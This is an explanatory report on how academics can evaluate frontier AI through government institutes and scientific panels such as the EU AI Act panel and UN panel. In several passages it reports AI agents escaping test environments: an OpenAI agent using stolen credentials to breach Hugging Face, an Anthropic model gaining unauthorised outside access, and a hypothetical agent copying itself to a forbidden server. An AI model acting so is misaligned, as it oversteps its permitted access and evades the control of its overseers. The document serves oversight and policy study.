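Good publication terms help little if the people who know the facts are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The two sides disagree about the reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

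In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was part of his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

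OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify the information or the policies.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Without knowing what the three shared, an outsider can't tell which account is better.

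The dispute is not evidence that OpenAI changed or suppressed METR's findings. METR had already published its report on the incident, and in November it agreed to do further work inside OpenAI. But even an evaluator that can publish freely may depend on employees to explain logs or mention documents it doesn't know about. The developer can dismiss those employees, and its contract with the evaluator may not protect them. In their letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators may learn less from staff, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

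The agreement that Apollo Research announced five weeks later bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against gossip and honest mistakes, and it may reassure employees that a casual remark won't appear in a report. But it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something an employee has disclosed. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell them what the employee said.

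## Working through government AI institutes

An academic who can't get acceptable terms from a developer may do better working with a government. Governments can negotiate access to models on behalf of a country. They have secure buildings and vetted staff, so they can hold material that an open university department can't. They can also pay for people and experiments, in addition to the public computing that academics already share.

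Academics usually work with a government AI institute in one of three ways:

- Consortium membership: the university signs a contract with the agency and sends staff to its working groups. They help to write testing methods and standards, usually without pay.
- A grant: the institute pays for a project that the academic has proposed, and the academic normally publishes the results.
- A joint study: academics and the institute's own staff design and run the research together.

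In the United States, the usual contract for a consortium is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot legally give its partner money. The laboratory must protect trade secrets that a partner brings, and it can keep some commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years. These terms reassure companies but are less attractive to a professor who needs to fund a doctoral student and publish soon.

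### The American consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024, alongside a new US AI Safety Institute. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland joined about 200 other organisations, including the leading developers. Five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability testing, red teaming, and safety and security. Membership later grew to about 280, but FedScoop reported that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing.

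In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited more universities, companies and non-profits to join. NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening. The consortium now has six task groups. One is drafting standards for testing AI systems, another is looking for gaps in evaluation methods, and a third is writing templates for documenting models and data. NIST has also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on faults such as false reasoning and leaks of sensitive information.

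A professor who joins NIST's consortium can influence how other people test AI, but shouldn't expect to test an unreleased model. The standard paragraph that members must use to describe the consortium in public includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

The other terms are strict for a body that mostly discusses methods. Only organisations can join, and each must name in its contract everyone who contributes, even informally, so a new doctoral student has to wait for a signed amendment before contributing. Members may not add anything to the standard paragraph, and NIST asks them to submit op-eds and similar pieces for clearance. The FAQs don't mention research papers, so before signing, a university should get written confirmation of its right to publish results.

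### What the US institute's agreements amount to

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change reflects the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

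OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 for pre-release evaluations and joint research, and the institute renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Within six days of the announcement, the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

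All these agreements are voluntary, and neither developers nor other officials have a legal duty to act on what the institute finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives an example from 2026, when the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested them days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over. The system cards for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The US institute may have reported some privately, but outsiders can't tell.

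Since June 2026, much of the government's testing has had a second, classified route. An executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a secret benchmark for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days' access to these models before releasing them to selected partners. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to produce key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Academics therefore can't check whether the tests measure what officials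 think they measure.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Two of these, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, belong to universities. They already have secure facilities, which would solve the security problem that keeps most university departments out. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But the Defense Department sponsors both centres, so they would not be independent of the government, and their staff could probably publish little of what they learned.

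### British grants and industry money

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its US counterpart, which receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it also counts $5 million that the US institute has this year from a government loan. The two figures are roughly consistent, since eight times $10 million is a little over five times $15 million.

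Some of the British money goes to academics as grants. The first phase of the institute's Systemic Safety Grants opened in October 2024, offering £4 million for about 20 projects on how society can withstand AI's risks, with up to £200,000 for each. A £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with the same limit per project, for work on questions such as how to keep models from evading safeguards. A £200,000 grant could support a postdoctoral researcher for about two years, but it doesn't include the right to examine a closed model.

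The largest programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian government's institute and the charity Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about 21% of the total. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and some include computing resources.

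OpenAI said its donation would not affect how the institute selected projects and would only let it fund more of those it had already vetted. As with the Simons Foundation's mathematics fund, researchers don't depend on OpenAI for their next grant, but the subject suits the donors. An investigation into whether a developer had misled its customers would not fit the programme.

The institute's own position is more awkward because it tests OpenAI's models, relies on OpenAI to provide them, and now runs a fund to which OpenAI is a large contributor. The sum is small for both sides, and there is no sign that the money has changed a test result. But a professional auditor would normally have to avoid or declare such a tie. The institute could remove the problem by having a separate research council run the fund.

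### Measuring how well AI persuades people

The institute's work on persuasion with Oxford University is a good example of a joint study. Some of the researchers belong to both organisations. Christopher Summerfield, for example, is an Oxford professor who has also worked as a research director at the institute.

The first large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political claim, discussed it with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned people to different models and persuasion strategies. They used 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

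Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective approach, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

That study compared AI systems with one another. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared them with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems beat the debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more telling because donors give up money, whereas a survey participant can move a slider just to be polite. It is still a relative figure, and it doesn't show how an AI would do against a canvasser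 the donor already knows and trusts.

The government mainly contributed scale to the 2025 persuasion study. The team could query publicly available models and train open ones itself, so a university could have done the same work without special access. But a university would find it harder to pay the participants. At an assumed £1.50 each, 76,977 people would cost about £115,000, more than half of the largest Systemic Safety Grant. A study of that size can detect far smaller differences than the MIT Media Lab's ChatGPT trial could. It also used no developer's private records, so another well-funded team could repeat it.

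### Institutes inside universities and research bodies

Britain and the United States put their institutes inside government. Singapore, Canada and India have given universities and research organisations a larger part.

| Country | Where the work happens | Public money | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government named as its AI safety institute in May 2024 | S$50 million for the centre, which opened in 2022 | The centre, within the purposes its public funders set |
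| Canada | A government institute launched in November 2024, with a research programme at CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation | C$50 million over five years for the whole institute | Researchers propose projects through CIFAR, while the government directs others through its National Research Council |
| India | A "hub and spoke" institute announced in January 2025, with a government hub and universities and other partners as spokes | Project funding through the national IndiaAI Mission | The government announces themes, and institutions apply |

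In Singapore the researchers are university employees, so a minister can't simply reassign them. But the arrangement depends on one centre, and a government that disliked the centre's findings could let its funding lapse.

Canada's division of work between CIFAR and the National Research Council seems the most useful protection for academics. Two professors, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, lead the CIFAR programme. Officials who need urgent answers can commission research through the Council without taking over the CIFAR researchers' agenda. CIFAR still relies heavily on public money, so this arrangement protects the researchers' choice of projects better than their budget.

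India spreads the work most widely. Before announcing the institute, the government had already selected projects at several universities, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on removing unwanted information from models. If the institute changed its priorities, the universities would keep their staff and methods. But many small projects are harder to combine into a thorough assessment of one model, and few participating institutions could handle a developer's confidential information alone.

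Being based at a university doesn't give any of these institutes a right to examine frontier models. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so the three governments have less leverage over them than the US government does.

### From dependence on developers to dependence on ministers

Critics can object that an academic who works through an institute only trades dependence on a developer for dependence on a government. A minister can change the institute's purpose, and the institute still needs the developer's consent to access its model. The change at the US institute since 2025 is the best test of this objection.

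The institute's mission changed first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The renamed institute became industry's main point of contact in government. According to NIST, its mission is now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This narrower focus leaves less room for professors who study discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots.

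*Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent consortium members, including universities, a revised agreement that removed earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. NIST now asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Academics who had joined to work on the earlier priorities could realistically only sign the new agreement or leave.

In June 2026 officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republicans and Democrats both objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued in a letter that open findings help outside researchers. His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

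The institute still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the institute's news includes entries on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both released after the pause began to be discussed in June or later. The institute has also published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. The work it no longer publishes is mostly on American models. In late 2024, it had published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

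Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in August that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). An academic who relies on the institute's published results can therefore be misled about the field as a whole, even when each result is accurate.

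The leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months. The Associated Press says he resigned, but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

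A White House official justified the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for the move has some weight, because the institute's findings had little influence when it was further from those decisions. But critics fear that officials could alter or soften the findings to please the industry, and readers who never see the original report can't rule that out.

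Transformer's sources said that the institute was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under the previous administration. It kept respected specialists such as Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and evaluated a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the British institute. The government changed the institute's purpose and what it could publish more than it changed the daily technical work. Academics who study fairness have lost a partner, though those who want to improve a test for biological weapons may notice little difference.

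Britain has had a milder version of the same experience. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its budget, continued to publish, and went ahead with the persuasion research. The government has said from the beginning that the institute is not a regulator. Developers therefore have less reason to hide problems from it, but the institute has no remedy when one refuses, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

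American developers have also made promises to the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a "Joint Commitment" in September covering independent audits and stronger internal controls. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

If Congress passed the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act, it would make the US institute difficult to abolish by writing its functions into law, and would raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that this would let the institute do slightly more of what it does now. The administration could still appoint its director and choose which risks to prioritize. For academics, the most valuable addition to the act would be a requirement that the institute publish its evaluations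 after a fixed delay, except for details that would help an attacker.

Until then, a grant is safer than membership for a researcher who wants to keep control of their research question. The institute can decline to renew a grant, but the researcher already has the money, the method and usually the right to publish. Work that depends on the institute's access to a developer is the most vulnerable, because either the minister or the company can end it.

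## Advising governments through scientific panels

Academics can also advise governments by serving on scientific panels while keeping their university posts. The EU's AI Act created one such panel and gave it a few legal powers, and the United Nations has another. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, leads a third group, which writes the International AI Safety Report.

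### How the EU chose its experts

The European Commission took applications for its scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Their main job is to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities can also ask for their help.

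The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission selects members for their expertise and independence. If suitable people apply, the panel must include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Together, these nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

Of the 60 members on the European Commission's published list, 49 count toward the panel's European quota, one more than the minimum. All 27 EU countries have a seat. The other 11 members include two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians. The quota gives the panel legitimacy across Europe, but it leaves few places for people from the United States and Britain, where many of the specialist evaluators work.

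During their term, members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule covers far more than frontier developers, so a professor who advises a company that sells hiring software might have to stop. Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant facts about close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

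Of the five questions about independence, the panel does best on who pays, because the Commission pays its members for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members can also start work on their own initiative, for example to raise a problem that the Office has overlooked, but the regulation provides no fee for this work.

### Who the members are

Most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, according to the Commission. The University of Cambridge reports that three members belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two more used to. One of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel.

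At least five members have worked at organisations that test frontier models: Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen at METR, and Adam Gleave at FAR.AI. Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2026 auditing proposal, is also a member. Unlike most university researchers, these people know how developers work from the inside. The panel has no seats for companies. They can join the Advisory Forum, a separate body that the Commission appointed on the same day, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

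### Sending a qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Suppose a member tests a newly released AI agent through an ordinary account. In 3 of 50 runs, the agent copies itself to a server it was told to leave alone. Hospitals in several EU countries use the agent.

1. **Grounds.** Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel needs reason to suspect one of two things. The model may pose a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or it may meet the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The member in this example would rely on the first ground.
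2. **Vote.** A simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 of the 60. If only 40 people vote and 25 are in favour, the alert fails. The panel's own rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing.
3. **Content.** The alert must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Here the panel would describe the version of the agent, the instructions and the three failures.
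4. **Deadline.** The panel sends the alert through a secure system, and the AI Office has two weeks to process it. The Office can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks start only when it has received everything.
5. **Decision.** The Office can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures to reduce the risk. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the Office goes ahead, three panel members advise the Commission on what to do. Otherwise it closes the alert.

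This procedure suits academics, because they need only show reason for suspicion, and a few transcripts from an ordinary account can do that.

But the Commission has no duty to investigate. The regulation also doesn't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information. The list of documents the Commission must publish includes the panel's opinions and recommendations but not its alerts. So the public might never learn that 31 experts had issued a warning and the Office hadn't acted on it.

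If the panel wants the developer's internal records before it votes, at least a third of its members (20 people) must authorise the rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, to ask the AI Office for them. The rapporteur must show that the panel can't do the task without the records and is asking for no more than it needs. If the Office agrees, the Commission can demand the records from the developer, but only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them. When the panel votes on an alert that relies on such records, at least 28 of the 31 members in favour would not have read them and would have to trust the three who had.

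### Evaluating a model for the Commission

Panel members can also test a model for the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the office has received are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts from the panel or elsewhere to do the evaluation, as long as they meet the panel's standards of expertise and independence.

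The Commission can ask for access through an API (the connection that lets software use a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state a reason, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

An expert given only API access could have little more than a paying customer gets. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules also covered access to model weights and infrastructure, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Weights would give an expert far deeper access than outside testers usually get. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, supported the draft's broad access powers.

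The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the technical means of access, how the Commission selects experts, and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August.

Shortly before that, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act. It did not change the evaluation powers in Article 92. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in that article.

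In pre-release testing, the developer decides whom to invite. An appointment of this kind would solve that problem for a professor, because a developer that refuses the Commission's expert risks a fine. In return, the expert gives up some freedom, since the Commission decides which model to examine and why. Evaluations can also come late. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (September 2026) reported on one such delay.

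### The meeting of 9 October 2026

The panel's first urgent subject was a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on these incidents. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor the newest models.

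Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily provided documents, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews.

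Panel members then suggested questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company could have ignored the same questions from an academic with an ordinary account.

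The Commission's account of the panel's next meeting, on 23 November, mentions no qualified alert or formal opinion. Almost six months after their appointment, the members were still scoping their first projects, which cover evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An alert about the escapes would have added little, since the Office was already investigating them. The panel will be more useful if it identifies dangers before the press reports them.

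It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal test, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as raising this question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by panel member Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, argues that the Act did require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not cover future ones. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has the least power over a model during internal testing, when outsiders also know the least about it.

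### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN took applications until the end of October 2025, according to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General proposed.

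Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records a June session on the panel's work. According to a UN transcript, the two chairs then presented a preliminary report shortly before governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The International AI Safety Report is older. Governments agreed to it at the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and Bengio has led it from the start. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. At a public session that month, five months before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Bengio called the rapid rise of autonomous agents a notable change since the first edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital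 Ministers Of* (2026).

| | EU Scientific Panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Help to enforce the AI Act and warn of systemic risks | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Summarise research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Selection | The Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly, after an open call | The chair chooses the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel |
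| Money and staff | The Commission | Support from the UN Secretariat | The British government, whose AI Security Institute provides the secretariat |
| Latest output | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Preliminary report, mid-2026 | Second edition, February 2026 |
| Testing | The Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model | None | None |

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report summarize other people's findings. They can show a minister in a country with no AI institute which findings are well supported and which rest on one company's claims. But neither has the power to demand documents, and if nobody has tested a model for some danger, neither can provide the missing evidence.

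Governments may also want to influence what such a panel writes. Before the UN settled the design of its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. Footnotes are a good compromise because readers can see both the scientists' conclusion and the objection to it, whereas if officials could edit the text, readers would see only the edited version.

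### Relying on what developers disclose

Critics can object that a panel of scientists knows only what companies choose to reveal. Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed research, but that relying on it excludes the most current information, which the leading companies hold. A panel can keep up by citing preprints and system cards, but then the developers will have written much of its evidence.

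Carnegie proposed several complementary efforts. The EU panel is the best candidate to fill this gap because the Commission can compel companies to answer. That power mattered in the first requests, because the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough.

A developer's answer to a request for information can still be incomplete or wrong. In November, The Future Society and other groups pointed out in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations. The Commission could use panel members for this work. However, the AI Office decides whether to act on what the panel tells it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that the Commission was already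 facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

Panels that report once a year also have difficulty keeping up with new evidence. The Oxford group proposed that the UN panel's working groups publish reports every six months, with extra ones on urgent topics, and release drafts as soon as they approve them. This would help with a subject like agents, where the evidence changed greatly within months of the safety report's second edition.

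### What members can say in public

EU panel members must not reveal confidential information they learn through their work. METR and Apollo Research have negotiated the right to tell readers when a company's redactions limit their conclusions, but the EU regulation gives panel members no similar right. A professor who had read a developer's internal records and thought the Office was wrong to close an alert could not publish the evidence, and might not be able to mention that it existed.

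The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it can withhold material that would disclose business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The second exception is more worrying for an independent scientist, because it protects the government that receives the advice. An opinion that embarrassed the Commission during trade talks with the United States might fall under it.

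Defenders of the secrecy duty can reply that developers would resist giving their records to people who were free to publish them, and that panel members can see the records only if they keep them secret. The duty also doesn't cover what members learn in their own laboratories or from public sources, and Herbosch's article shows that a member can openly discuss weaknesses in the law. If three members ask, the panel can also hold hearings with outside groups, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. The safest course for an academic who suspects a problem is to test the public model and publish the results before asking for any confidential records.

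### Experts with ties to the industry

Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and another panel member, Jacob Hilton, used to work for OpenAI. The ban on jobs and contracts applies only during a member's term, so it excludes neither of them. It also doesn't mention shares, which a member would have to declare.

Specialist evaluators are a harder case because METR and Apollo Research now have contracts with OpenAI, which gives everyone on their staff a tie to the company, even those who have no contract with it themselves. The regulation bars contracts between a provider and "the expert" and leaves the Commission to decide whether an employer's contract could also compromise an expert's independence.

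Excluding all such people would reduce conflicts of interest, but the panel would know less about what to ask a developer. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission can usually give a task to someone else, and it must consider conflicts of interest when assigning tasks. Conflicts are harder to handle in votes on alerts. The regulation doesn't explicitly require a member with a conflict to abstain, though the panel's rules of procedure could. An alert always needs 31 votes, so each abstention makes it harder to pass. If six members abstained on an alert about OpenAI, 31 of the remaining 54, or 57%, would have to support it.

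Bengio leads the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. He is one of many contributors to each, and governments have good reason to want him. But if all three bodies reach the same conclusion, a minister should not treat it as three independent opinions.

A member could also leave the panel and go straight to work for a developer, because the regulation imposes no waiting period. Brundage and his co-authors recommended a waiting period for professional auditors. The EU could adopt the same rule for panel members who have read a company's confidential records, though it would probably have to pay them more to make up for the lost opportunities.
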